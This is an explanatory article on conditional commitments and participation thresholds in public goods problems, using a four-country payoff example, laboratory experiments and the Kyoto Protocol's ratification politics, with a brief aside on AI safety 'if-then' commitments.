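# Conditional commitments: promises that take effect only if others reciprocate

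## What a conditional commitment is and what problem it addresses

A conditional commitment is a promise to act that binds its maker only if specified others also act or commit to act. For example, a flat owner might offer to pay her share of a new roof once every other owner in the building has signed up. The event that makes the promise binding is its trigger, which in this case is the last of the other owners' signatures. Governments write such promises into treaties and climate pledges, and donors make them when they offer to match other people's gifts. The idea also appears in the debate over whether AI developers would slow down if their rivals did.

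People make conditional commitments to guard against free riding, or enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. For example, an apartment building's roof keeps the rain off every owner, including any who didn't help pay for it.

### Four countries and a shared benefit

Take four countries, A, B, C and D. Each decides whether to pay 1 towards a shared project, and each payment gives 0.4 to every country, the payer included. A single payment therefore produces 1.6 in total, more than it costs, but the country that makes it gets only 0.4 back. The net results for any one country are these:

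| Other countries that pay | Result if it pays | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

In every row, the country is 0.6 better off if it keeps its money. Yet each country gains 0.6 if all four pay and nothing if none pays. If each government acts in its own interest, none pays, and all four are worse off than if they had all paid. Economists call this a public goods game. Anwar and Georgalos (2024), in *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, give the general condition that the total return on each unit paid must be greater than 1 and smaller than the number of members. Here the return is 1.6 and there are four members.

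If A simply promises to pay, the others have reason to doubt it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of the same problem, each player gains from the other's cooperation, so each has a reason to promise cooperation falsely, and the other should discount the promise (Krellner and Han, 2025, *Words are not Wind*). Believing the promise would not help much either. If B is certain that A will pay, B moves from the first row of the table to the second, where keeping the money is still better by 0.6. An honest unconditional promise therefore gives each of the others 0.4 without changing anyone's decision.

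Making a promise conditional can remove both the gain from free riding and the risk of contributing alone. *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022) analysed a game in which each player can send the fixed message "I contribute if all the others send this same message, and otherwise I contribute nothing." A mediator then carries out whatever the messages imply. Suppose B, C and D have sent it. If A sends it too, all four contribute and A gains 0.6. If A doesn't, nobody contributes and A gets nothing, rather than the 1.2 it would have gained by free riding. A also runs no risk by sending the message, because it contributes nothing if any of the others doesn't send it.

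A smaller group could not do better by breaking away, since three countries that pay without the fourth get 0.2 each, and two get −0.2. Gürdal and colleagues prove more generally that when each unit paid returns more than 1/n to each of n members (here 0.4 against 0.25), no group can leave the arrangement and make all its members better off. In their laboratory sessions, almost all groups used the conditional message when it could produce this kind of stable outcome, and cooperation stayed high. When the available messages allowed only inefficient outcomes, far fewer players used them and cooperation dropped.

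Much depends on that mediator, who contributes on the players' behalf. Countries rarely have one, and this causes most of the problems with real conditional commitments.

### The parts of a conditional commitment

In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) represent a conditional commitment as a function that gives the minimum action its maker must take for every combination of actions by the others. In the example, A's function equals 1 if B, C and D each pay 1, and 0 otherwise. Outside a model, the promise needs five parts: an act, a trigger, evidence that the trigger has occurred, someone to judge that evidence, and a way out if the others stop.

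Both the promised act and the condition that triggers it have to be definite. Heitzig and colleagues complain that very few national pledges under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, include conditions, and that most of those conditions are too vague or too hard to compare to have much effect. If A offers to "do more" once others make "comparable efforts", nobody can tell what A owes or when.

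It also matters whether a promise is triggered by the others' actions or by their commitments. If each of the four countries promises to pay once the other three have paid, they all wait for one another and no one pays. They can avoid this by each promising to pay once the other three have committed to the same terms, so that all four payments come due when the last country signs.

Outsiders can usually tell whether someone signed a commitment more easily than whether they kept it. In Krellner and Han's model, everyone knows without error whether two parties have made a commitment, but each observer has some chance of misjudging whether a party kept it.

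Somebody then has to judge whether the others have done enough. If A decides, it can always conclude that they have not. If the others decide, A may have to keep its promise on their word alone. An outside body or a mechanical test avoids both problems, if all four will accept it.

Releasing the other parties when one defaults helps deter default. Suppose payments fall due every year and D stops paying. If A, B and C remain bound, they get 0.2 each while D gets 1.2. If D's default releases them, the scheme collapses and D loses the 0.6 a year it would have had, so D has a reason to keep paying. The drawback is that one country's bad year can end the whole scheme. Heitzig and colleagues favour smooth schedules over single steps for this reason. Under a smooth schedule, a country in recession can lower its offer, and the other countries' obligations adjust without a change in the law.

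### Two doubts about credibility

A promise is credible when others have reason to believe that its maker will keep it even if doing so leaves the maker worse off. A conditional commitment can lack credibility in two ways.

The maker of a conditional commitment may not act once the condition is met. If B, C and D have already paid, A gets 0.6 if it pays and 1.2 if it does not. The condition gave the others a reason to pay, but it doesn't make A pay. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described the two-player case, in which both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal, but whoever moves second has an incentive to cheat. If they must move at the same time, both need to be able to make enforceable promises.

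Schelling also showed that a conditional commitment can combine a threat and a promise. In one of his games, a player must commit to doing the opposite of what he would otherwise prefer, whichever way the other player moves, and a threat alone is not enough. The four countries need to back only the promise. A's threat is to pay nothing if the others refuse, which A would do anyway, so they have no reason to doubt it. This doesn't hold for a country that everyone expects to pay regardless, and Heitzig and colleagues remark that countries that already act unconditionally have less left to offer. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, groups the means of backing a commitment into three types: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. A would use the first by handing its payment to a third party before the others decide.

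The other doubt is whether the trigger can ever occur. A may sincerely offer to pay if all four pay, while D's government will never agree. Or A may have chosen a trigger it knows is out of reach, so that it can appear cooperative without paying. Deposits and penalties on A don't solve this problem, which requires a change in either the trigger or D's position. The two failures can be hard to tell apart from outside, because until the trigger occurs, A pays nothing whether or not its promise is sincere.

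Even a credible promise may not be enough to raise others' contributions. *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (2018) reports a laboratory game with one leader and three followers. The leader's conditional promise could raise contributions if it was credible and if keeping it made a substantial difference to the followers' welfare, but both effects were significant only where the leader did not take a disproportionate share of the gains.

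### Retaliation, contracts and "if-then" commitments

Retaliation in a repeated relationship can also sustain cooperation. If the four countries face the same choice every year, and all of them stop paying for good after any refusal, a country that cheats gains an extra 0.6 once and then forgoes 0.6 in every later year. That can be enough to deter cheating, but it requires future rounds that the parties care about, and the response comes only after somebody has lost money. A conditional commitment states its terms before anyone acts and can work in a single round. Heitzig and colleagues count this as an advantage of their scheme, which doesn't need a gradual build-up of effort or reciprocity over time. However, their simulations assume full compliance, and they concede that if the resulting laws are only weakly binding, countries would need monitoring and sanctions, as in any treaty.

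An enforceable contract is one way to back a conditional commitment, since a court can make the defaulting party pay, but many conditional commitments have no court to enforce them. Krellner and Han propose that reputation can take the court's place. In their model, 100 agents meet in random pairs, and a commitment exists only if both partners agree to it, as with marriage vows. Observers judge agents only by what they do within commitments, thinking well of those who cooperate and badly of those who defect. In the simulations, agents who committed only with partners they trusted and then kept their word became very common, and cooperation was stable. This shows that reputation can replace a court in principle, but it is weaker evidence about four governments, which have few potential partners and many other reasons to deal with one another.

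The similar-sounding term "if-then commitment" means something else in AI policy. In a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute on international affairs, it is a commitment that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and development or release must be delayed if they are not ready. The primer's main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Several AI companies have adopted safety policies along these lines. The trigger is what a developer's own model can do, regardless of how rivals behave. An if-then commitment therefore does not address the free-riding problem, because a developer that halts work on a dangerous model bears the burden of halting whether or not its competitors halt too.

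### How many people cooperate if others do

Experiments suggest that many people care about more than their own return, contrary to the assumption behind the table of payoffs. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 Zurich undergraduates into groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens. Every token contributed returned 0.4 to each member, as in the four-country example. Each student first chose an unconditional contribution, then filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, the experimenters used the table of one randomly chosen member and the unconditional contributions of the other three, so every entry could cost real money. The students played only once, so nobody could build a reputation. A selfish player should have written zero in all 21 boxes.

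Thirteen students, about 30%, did exactly that. Twenty-two (50%) were what the researchers call conditional cooperators, who gave more the more the others gave. Another six (14%) raised their contributions until the others averaged about half their tokens, then lowered them again. But the conditional cooperators tended to favour themselves. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and just 11.9% of the entries in this group's tables were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues infer that if such people played repeatedly, each would give slightly less than the others had, and contributions would keep falling, as they do in most repeated experiments.

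The result came from a sample of 44, but it has held up well in later studies. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and again found conditional cooperation to be the most common pattern, with free riding frequent and unconditional giving very rare. The share of conditional cooperators depends on how strictly one defines the type. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) put 38.8% of participants in a group that matches others' average contributions almost one for one. When Anwar and Georgalos had players contribute in sequence, about a quarter behaved as the theory under test predicted, most of the rest were conditional cooperators, and a small minority were free riders.

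These shares vary with the incentives. Baader, Gächter and colleagues found that people reciprocate more often when defecting would gain them less and when it would hurt the other player more, and concluded that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait". All of this evidence comes from individuals playing for modest sums, a situation quite different from a finance ministry's.

A willingness to cooperate if others do is a disposition and binds nobody. If 30% of people are free riders, only about a quarter of randomly drawn groups of four contain none, and a single free rider is enough to start the decline in cooperation. A conditional commitment does not depend on goodwill in the same way, because even a purely selfish member of the group does better by signing, provided the commitment is binding.

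Governments, donors and researchers have developed several forms of conditional commitment. A treaty with a participation threshold binds nobody until enough states have joined. A country can offer to do more as other countries do more, or make a climate pledge that depends on outside finance. Other forms include matching and rebate schemes for contributions. In some designs, each side's promise depends directly on the other's. In others, all participants accept a common commitment, measured in a single unit, on condition that the rest do too.

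## Why a participation threshold can stop free riding, and when it fails

Most environmental treaties include a participation threshold, which may be a number of members or their share of something such as emissions. Without one, A, B and C could sign a treaty to pay into the shared project while D stayed out. Each member would get 0.2 and D would get 1.2, twice what it would get by joining.

A threshold of four works like the conditional message that Gürdal and colleagues studied. If D refuses, nobody pays and D gets 0. Every country, including D, is now pivotal, which means that its refusal alone would stop the agreement from taking effect.

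The threshold could also be lower. If s countries pay, each of them receives a net 0.4s − 1, which is positive only if s is above 2.5, so three is the smallest group that gains from paying. The table shows one country's result under thresholds of three and four, assuming countries outside the treaty pay nothing.

| Other countries that sign | Threshold of three: sign | Threshold of three: refuse | Threshold of four: sign | Threshold of four: refuse |
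|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

With four countries and a threshold of three, a country wants to sign if exactly two others do, but wants to stay out if all three others do. With a threshold of four, signing is never worse than refusing, and it is better when the other three have signed.

A threshold of four still doesn't guarantee that anyone signs. If B, C and D all refuse, A gets 0 whether or not it signs, and the same is true for each of the others. "Nobody joins" is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no country can do better by changing its own decision alone. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, analysed this game with the same four players and the same return of 0.4. They found that when the threshold is at least the smallest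 profitable group, self-interested players either form an agreement of exactly the threshold size or form none. They add that one may regard the failures as unstable, because a player gains nothing by refusing. That is less reassuring if signing has a small drawback, since a government that uses up political support to ratify a treaty it expects to fail is slightly worse off than one that refuses.

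The treaty's success may then depend on what each government expects the others to do. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article on treaty ratification, describes participation thresholds as a common response to uncertainty about other states' willingness to cooperate.

### Assurance contracts

Private fundraisers use the same device, called an assurance contract. Contributors pledge money towards a project, and if the pledges fall short of a stated target, the organiser either collects nothing or refunds everyone. All-or-nothing crowdfunding works this way. Nobody can lose money on a half-funded project, but nobody pledging is still an equilibrium, for the same reason as in the treaty.

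In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract to remove it. The organiser promises a bonus to everyone who pledged if the total falls short. In return, the organiser can keep a profit if the project goes ahead.

Suppose an organiser offers such a contract to the four countries. If all four sign, each pays 1 towards the project and a fee of 0.1. If fewer sign, nobody pays and each country that signed receives 0.1.

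| Other countries that sign | Refuse | Sign an ordinary assurance contract | Sign a dominant assurance contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Signing now beats refusing in every row, so a country doesn't need to guess what the others will do. All four sign, and the organiser collects 0.4 in fees and never pays the bonus. "Nobody signs" is no longer an equilibrium, because any country could gain 0.1 by signing alone.

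This depends on requiring all four signatures. With a threshold of three, a country that expects the other three to sign would get 0.5 by joining them and 1.2 by staying out, so one country would free ride. The bonus would still rule out total failure, because a country that expects too few others to sign would gain by signing.

The organiser also has to know roughly what the project is worth to each country, because misjudging one of them can lose the organiser money. Suppose D gets only 0.2 from each payment instead of 0.4. If all four signed, D would receive 0.8 and pay 1.1, so it refuses when the others sign, and the organiser owes A, B and C a total of 0.3. If the organiser might be unable to pay the bonus, nobody has a reason to sign. Among governments, it isn't obvious who would take on the risk of such a loss.

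### How countries choose the threshold

The four countries have to agree on the threshold before they can sign anything. Suppose each thinks all four are equally likely to be the one left out of a three-member treaty. With a threshold of three, a country has a three-in-four chance of getting 0.2 and a one-in-four chance of getting 1.2, an average of 0.45. With a threshold of four, it gets 0.6. A self-interested country would therefore vote for four if it expects the treaty to form either way. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) prove more generally that players who care only about their own expected return vote for whichever threshold produces the largest total gain.

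The vote changes if D already knows that it will stay out, because D then prefers a threshold of three, which makes A, B and C pivotal and gives D 1.2. This may help explain why all the countries in a negotiation often agree on a participation threshold even though some of them don't intend to sign the treaty, a puzzle that Carraro and colleagues took up in 2003. The published version, *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009), models treaty-making as a three-stage game in which countries choose the threshold as well as whether to join. In equilibrium, some countries join and others don't, and a binding threshold keeps the members from leaving.

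In *Creating a good atmosphere*, Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) examined how high the threshold for a climate treaty should be. They concluded that the best level changes fairly little with circumstances, which is useful to negotiators who can't measure each country's costs and benefits precisely. They also found that having more countries may improve the prospects for a treaty, although larger groups are usually thought to suffer more from free riding.

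Choosing a threshold is harder when countries differ. Suppose again that D gets only 0.2 from each payment. If all four pay, A, B and C get 0.6 each and D loses 0.2, for a total of 1.6. If only A, B and C pay, they get 0.2 each and D gets 0.6, for a total of 1.2. Full participation is better for the group, but D would veto it. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) studies unequal countries that choose the threshold themselves, and also finds that requiring full participation would be efficient.

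A, B and C could win D over by giving it 0.1 each, which would leave D with 0.1 and each of the others with 0.5. But if D expects them to go ahead without it, it can get 0.6 by staying out, so it will demand more than 0.8 in total to join. They could still afford this, because D's payment is worth 0.4 to each of them, or 1.2 in total, but most of that gain would go to D.

Li, Fujita and Zhang (2024), in *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and Minimum Participation Rule*, apply the threshold to "supporters", the countries that compensate the rest. In their model, a minimum number of supporters must commit to paying. Under certain conditions, every country except the supporters then joins the agreement.

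It can also be better to let reluctant countries stay out. Harstad argues in *Flexible Integration* that flexible cooperation does better than a rigid arrangement when members differ greatly and their actions have little effect on one another. Among rules that treat members alike, the best he finds combines a minimum participation rule with a mandatory one. His example, the European Union, has institutions that might enforce a mandatory rule, but most treaties have to rely on the minimum alone.

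### Whether members pay once the threshold is met

These calculations assume that countries pay once the treaty is in force. The threshold can't ensure this because it includes no penalty for not paying, and D still gains 0.6 if it signs and then doesn't pay. A penalty above 0.6 would remove this incentive.

Most experiments on thresholds assume that members will keep their promise to contribute. Members of an agreement contributed automatically in the sessions that Gerber and colleagues ran, and in the main sessions of *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009). Kosfeld and colleagues also ran a check in which members chose their own contributions and faced effective punishment for holding back. Players learned more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same. This shows that punishment can replace automatic contributions, but not what happens without either.

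Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, where neighbours played a public goods game in groups of five. Agents could commit to cooperate, but they could also commit and then contribute nothing. A commitment took effect only if enough of the group committed. Agents tended to copy neighbours who earned more.

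Without penalties, most thresholds produced about as much cooperation as having no commitments. When the threshold was low, the surviving agents were those that never committed, some of them free riders. When it was high, only committed agents survived, including many that broke their commitments. At a threshold of three out of five, however, agents that cooperated only under certain conditions gained an advantage over unconditional free riders, and cooperation rose somewhat.

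Once Flores and Han added fines for broken commitments, high thresholds did best. Commitments often took effect in those groups, so cheats often paid the fine. Weak fines did more at intermediate thresholds, where they sustained some cooperation even when the return on contributions was low. The simulated agents imitate their neighbours and don't plan ahead as a government might, so the specific thresholds shouldn't be applied to treaties. But the simulation suggests that a high threshold works better with a penalty than without one.

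### Holding out and settling for less

The argument for a threshold of four also depends on a refusal being final. If only three of the four countries are needed, each would like to refuse first, so that the treaty needs all of the other three. McEvoy tested this prediction in *Not it* (2010), using threshold games played in real time. Players were more likely to rush to opt out when free riding paid more. But an early refusal works only if the others believe it is final. A treaty normally stays open to latecomers, so A, B and C may wait for D to reconsider while D waits for them to go ahead.

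With a threshold of four, D gains nothing by refusing unless the other three change the rule afterwards. They have good reason to change it, because once D has refused, A, B and C each get 0 if they keep to the threshold and 0.2 if they sign a new treaty among themselves. If D expects them to sign the new treaty, refusing the original one is worth 1.2 to D and signing it is worth 0.6, so the threshold no longer deters free riding. Kosfeld and colleagues likewise question whether players in their own model who care only about money could credibly commit to rejecting every smaller group.

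Gerber and colleagues tested this with 196 students in Hamburg. The students played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. In every round they decided at the same time whether to join an agreement that, if it took effect, would commit them to contributing all their tokens. In 17 groups the agreement needed all four members, and in 16 it needed at least three. Another 16 groups first tried for four and, if that failed, decided again with a threshold of three.

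| Threshold | Rounds with an agreement | Rounds with an agreement of all four | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 57% | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three | 44% | 9% | 9.3 |
| Four, then three | 53% | 35% | 12.4 |

The differences in the total number of agreements were not statistically significant, and the agreements reached under the threshold of three were smaller. The lower threshold required fewer members, but players were also less willing to join, which offset that advantage.

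When a second attempt was possible, full agreements fell from 57% of rounds to 35%, but the difference was only weakly significant. Average contributions were not significantly lower than under the strict rule. With 16 or 17 groups per rule, a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

Players didn't gain on average by holding out either. In the groups with a second attempt, players who stayed out earned 27.2 tokens a round, against 28.2 for the average player under the strict rule, though this gap was not significant. One reason is that second attempts were less likely to succeed than attempts in groups with a threshold of three from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that players learned from the first failure that somebody in the group meant to free ride, and that some of them then refused to allow it.

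### Groups that reject partial agreements

Such refusals are irrational for a player who cares only about money, but they can make a threshold of four credible. In a three-member treaty, A gets 0.2 while D gets 1.2. Economists often model dislike of being worse off than others by subtracting part of the gap from a player's payoff. In a group of four, the standard version subtracts α/3 times the gap, where α measures how strongly the player minds it. A's payoff becomes 0.2 − α/3. If α is above 0.6, this is negative, and A would rather have no treaty than one that D exploits.

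Kosfeld and colleagues show that a group of four needs at least two such players to rule out three-member agreements. With only one, that player could stay outside and the other three would form an agreement.

Their experiment in Amsterdam gave players a chance to act on this dislike. Groups of four played 20 rounds with 20 tokens each. Players first announced whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members would contribute everything. They then learned how many were willing, and each willing player could veto the organisation. Members shared its running cost of 2 tokens. Eleven groups played with a return of 0.4 per token, so an organisation needed three members to make a profit. Another eleven played with a return of 0.65 and needed only two. Self-interested players should have formed organisations of three and two respectively.

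Players mostly did neither. About 75% of the organisations they formed included all four players, and they repeatedly turned down smaller organisations that would have earned them money. They formed an organisation in 43% of rounds at the lower return and 61% at the higher. By the final rounds, between 70% and 100% of groups had an organisation. Players who insisted on full membership got more cooperation when they succeeded, but they also failed more often than the theory of self-interest predicts.

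In Hamburg, groups with a threshold of three formed three-member agreements in 35% of rounds, and Gerber and colleagues conclude that at most a third of their players strongly disliked inequality. The rules may partly explain the contrast with Amsterdam. A Hamburg player who hated being exploited could stay out and the other three could still proceed, whereas in Amsterdam anyone who had come forward could stop the agreement after seeing that somebody else had not. If a quarter of people would use such a veto, three people chosen at random would all accept only about 42% of the time.

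McEvoy and colleagues found deliberate blocking in groups of six that chose their own thresholds. In each of 20 rounds, their 72 participants voted on a threshold, seeing one another's votes as they changed, and then decided one by one whether to join. Joining cost 10, and each contribution returned about 4.5 to everyone. Players saw a running count of how many had joined or refused, and no one could reverse a decision, so they knew when their own choice would determine whether the group met the threshold.

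In half the groups, every contribution produced a return, so the largest gain came when all six members joined. These groups chose a threshold of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and the agreement formed in 82 of those, or 95%. The rate was 57% under the strict rule in Hamburg, where everyone decided at the same time. The designs differ in several ways, but the comparison suggests that visible, irreversible decisions help groups avoid a situation where nobody joins because nobody expects the others to.

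In the other half, contributions beyond the third produced nothing. The best result for the group was three members and three free riders, with each member gaining 3.5 and each outsider 13.5. Groups chose a threshold of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but the agreement formed in only 28 of them. In 29 of the 31 failures, the person who blocked the agreement had voted for a threshold of three or more (exactly three in 18 cases), so their vote is no evidence that they thought three members were too many.

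McEvoy and colleagues explain the reversal by the same dislike of inequality. Some people would like to be one of the three outsiders but would rather have no agreement than be one of the three members. They have reason to vote for a threshold of three and then refuse to join. The evidence comes from only six groups, whose members played together throughout, so a few stubborn people could account for many of the failures. Even so, groups in this half of the experiment chose a threshold of six in 31 rounds, although three of the six contributions would be wasted. Treaty negotiators may face the same trade-off, since a threshold that permits free riders may cost less to meet but be harder for the contributing countries to accept.

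## Entry-into-force thresholds in the Montreal, Kyoto and Paris treaties

After signing a treaty, a government must usually ratify it, often after a vote in parliament, before it can be bound. The treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it only when it enters into force. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto and Paris climate treaties could each enter into force only after enough states had ratified them and those states accounted for a large enough share of the pollution.

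| Treaty | Adopted | Ratifications needed | Share needed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | 16 September 1987 | 11 | Two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | 1 January 1989 |
| Kyoto | 11 December 1997 | 55 | 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | 16 February 2005 |
| Paris | 12 December 2015 | 55 | 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | 4 November 2016 |

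The Montreal clause, printed in full in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*, also set 1 January 1989 as the earliest starting date and required the parent treaty on the ozone layer to have met its own conditions for entry into force. If any condition was still unmet on that date, the Protocol would start 90 days after states had met them all. States met the conditions in time, according to a note in the copy on Qanoon.om, an Omani legal database.

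Governments negotiated both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement under the UNFCCC, the UN's 1992 climate convention. Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol required 55 ratifications and set a 55% emissions threshold. Only industrialised countries had emission targets under Kyoto, and only their emissions counted towards the 55% threshold, but ratifications by developing countries counted towards the required 55. Article 21 of the Paris Agreement counted all countries' emissions.

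Each ratification was a conditional commitment, triggered once both conditions were met. But the conditions protected only the first members. Once Kyoto was in force, a state that ratified was bound 90 days later, regardless of who else had stayed out. The treaty no longer needed that state's ratification to take effect, so the threshold gave it no reason to join. Kyoto also does not lapse if members leave. Article 27 allowed a party to give notice of withdrawal after three years, and when Canada left in 2012, the remaining members' obligations did not change.

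### How the American withdrawal made Russia pivotal

An official table that the UNFCCC issued with the Kyoto Protocol listed each industrialised country's share of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The total was 13.73 billion tonnes, of which the United States accounted for 36.1%, Russia for 17.4% and Japan for 8.5%. Since the treaty needed countries with 55% of these emissions, it could take effect without countries that held up to 45%, so the United States could not block it alone.

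In March 2001 the US administration declared its opposition to the Protocol. This left 8.9 percentage points to spare. The official figures give these results if every country not listed ratifies:

| Countries that stay out | Share that remains | Does the treaty start? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.3% | Yes |
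| United States, Japan and Australia | 53.2% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

Russia was now the only country that could stop the treaty by itself. Japan almost could, because without Japan and the United States, the other countries would have exceeded the threshold by only about 47,000 gigagrams, less than Denmark emitted.

If Australia stayed out too, Japan would be pivotal. The UNFCCC's *Status of ratification of the Convention and its Kyoto Protocol* (2005) dates Japan's acceptance to 4 June 2002, the day before Australia's prime minister, John Howard, announced that his country would not ratify. Japan therefore decided before Australia's refusal was final, when it was still a risk that everyone had to allow for.

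Germany was also pivotal. With the United States and Australia out, the treaty had 6.8 percentage points to spare, and Germany held 7.4%. But a pivotal country can extract concessions only if others believe it might stay out. Germany had little leverage because the European Union was the treaty's main supporter and nobody expected its largest member to refuse.

A simple headcount seldom gives one country such power. More than 180 states could count toward Kyoto's requirement of 55 ratifications, which they had met by May 2002, but no group of small states could replace Russia's 17.4% share of emissions. Ukraine's ratification in April 2004 added nothing to the emissions share because the official table covered only the 34 countries that had reported their emissions by December 1997.

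Russia's position grew stronger as others ratified. By the summer of 2004, countries with about 44% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions had joined, and only Russia or the United States had a large enough share to supply the remaining 11 percentage points. Russia's share was still based on 1990, although its emissions had fallen by roughly a third in the decade after the Soviet collapse.

A threshold of 44% would have let the Kyoto Protocol take effect without Russia, but its targets would then have covered less than half of the industrialized countries' emissions. A threshold of 64% would have given the United States a veto.

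### What Japan and Russia obtained

Countries also delayed ratifying because negotiators had not settled how the Protocol would work. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–27 July 2001* (2001) counts 84 signatures and 37 ratifications by the time ministers met in Bonn that July, and says most countries were waiting for the rules. Romania, with 1.2% of the emissions, was the only country in the official table that had ratified. After the American announcement, the EU had sent diplomats to Japan, Russia, Australia, Canada and Iran to maintain support for the treaty.

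Japan and Russia gained most visibly on forests. Growing trees absorb carbon dioxide, and the new rules let a country count some of what its managed forests absorbed towards its target, up to a national cap. The UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* lists annual caps of 13 million tonnes of carbon for Japan, 12 million for Canada and 1.24 million for Germany, which emitted nearly as much as Japan. Japan's cap equals about 48 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 4% of its 1990 emissions of that gas. Its target was a 6% cut across six gases, so forests could account for well over half of the required cut. Negotiators set the caps mostly by a general formula, but they also considered how much effort each country needed to meet its target.

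Russia's cap was at first 17.63 million tonnes. After Russia submitted its own figures, the UNFCCC's *Draft decision -/CP.7* raised the cap to 33 million, about 5% of Russia's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Russia hardly needed the increase to comply, since its target was only to stay at the 1990 level. But Kyoto allowed countries to sell spare emission rights, so a larger allowance gave Russia more to sell.

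Reporters at the time treated the forest rules as a concession needed for agreement. *U.S. Left Out of Warming Treaty* (Drozdiak, 2001) described an all-night session that ended in a compromise between Japan and the EU. RFE/RL, a US government-funded broadcaster, called the forest credits a key concession to Japan and Russia. According to edie's *Bonn delegates reach agreement on Kyoto Protocol*, the fear of further departures was thought to have given the more sceptical countries the stronger bargaining position. The article also reported that the agreement left out legally binding penalties, which Japan and Russia had opposed.

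In November 2000, a dispute between the EU and the United States over forest credits contributed to the failure of the conference in The Hague, according to PBS (2001). Eight months later the EU accepted the credits and dropped its demand for strict limits on how countries could meet their targets. C2ES's *Beyond Bonn* attributes the second concession largely to concerns from Japan, Australia and Canada, and notes that the United States had lobbied for the same flexibility. The EU thus gave the remaining countries much of what it had refused the United States, which suggests that the US withdrawal allowed them to demand more for their support. The emissions threshold doesn't fully explain the concessions, though, because Canada got nearly as large a forest allowance as Japan even though, with 3.3% of emissions, it could not have blocked the treaty unless Japan also stayed out.

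Japan accepted the Protocol seven months after negotiators completed the rules, while Russia waited three years. In May 2004 the EU concluded its talks with Russia on joining the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that this would help Russia's decision on Kyoto. No published agreement linked the two, but the timing fits the theory that a country whose consent is indispensable can ask for concessions unrelated to the treaty. Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November 2004, which started the 90-day countdown to entry into force for 128 parties, according to the climate secretariat's announcement, *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 2005* (Scoop, 2004). Kyoto became binding in 2005, the year by which Article 3 required industrialised countries to have made "demonstrable progress".

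### Montreal's restrictions on trade with non-parties

Kyoto's members had no penalty to use against the United States or Australia, but Montreal's members could penalize non-parties under Article 4, which restricted trade with them. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, members had to ban imports from non-parties of the controlled chemicals, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. They were later to ban imports of products containing these chemicals, and they also had to consider banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them.

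The Montreal Protocol also discouraged exports to non-parties. The treaty text published by the FCDO (1990), Britain's foreign ministry, defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties, so those exports counted against their own allowance. Article 4 exempted non-parties that the parties found to be in full compliance with the controls, so a country could avoid the restrictions by limiting its use of the chemicals as the treaty required, even if it didn't join.

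A threshold determines when a treaty enters into force and has no effect after that, whereas a trade rule makes it costly to stay outside for as long as the treaty is in force.

The four-country example shows how they can support each other. Suppose payments and returns are as before, but members also refuse to trade with outsiders. Each outsider then loses 0.3 per member, and each member loses 0.1 per outsider.

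| Other countries that sign | Trade rule alone: sign | Trade rule alone: refuse | With a threshold of three: sign | With a threshold of three: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With the trade rule alone, a country wants to sign only if all three others do, and the first to sign would lose 0.9. A threshold of three removes that risk. With the threshold alone, the fourth country could get 1.2 by staying out, but adding the trade rule reduces that to 0.3, less than the 0.6 it gets by signing. With both rules, signing is never worse than refusing, and all four countries can end up in the treaty although it needs only three.

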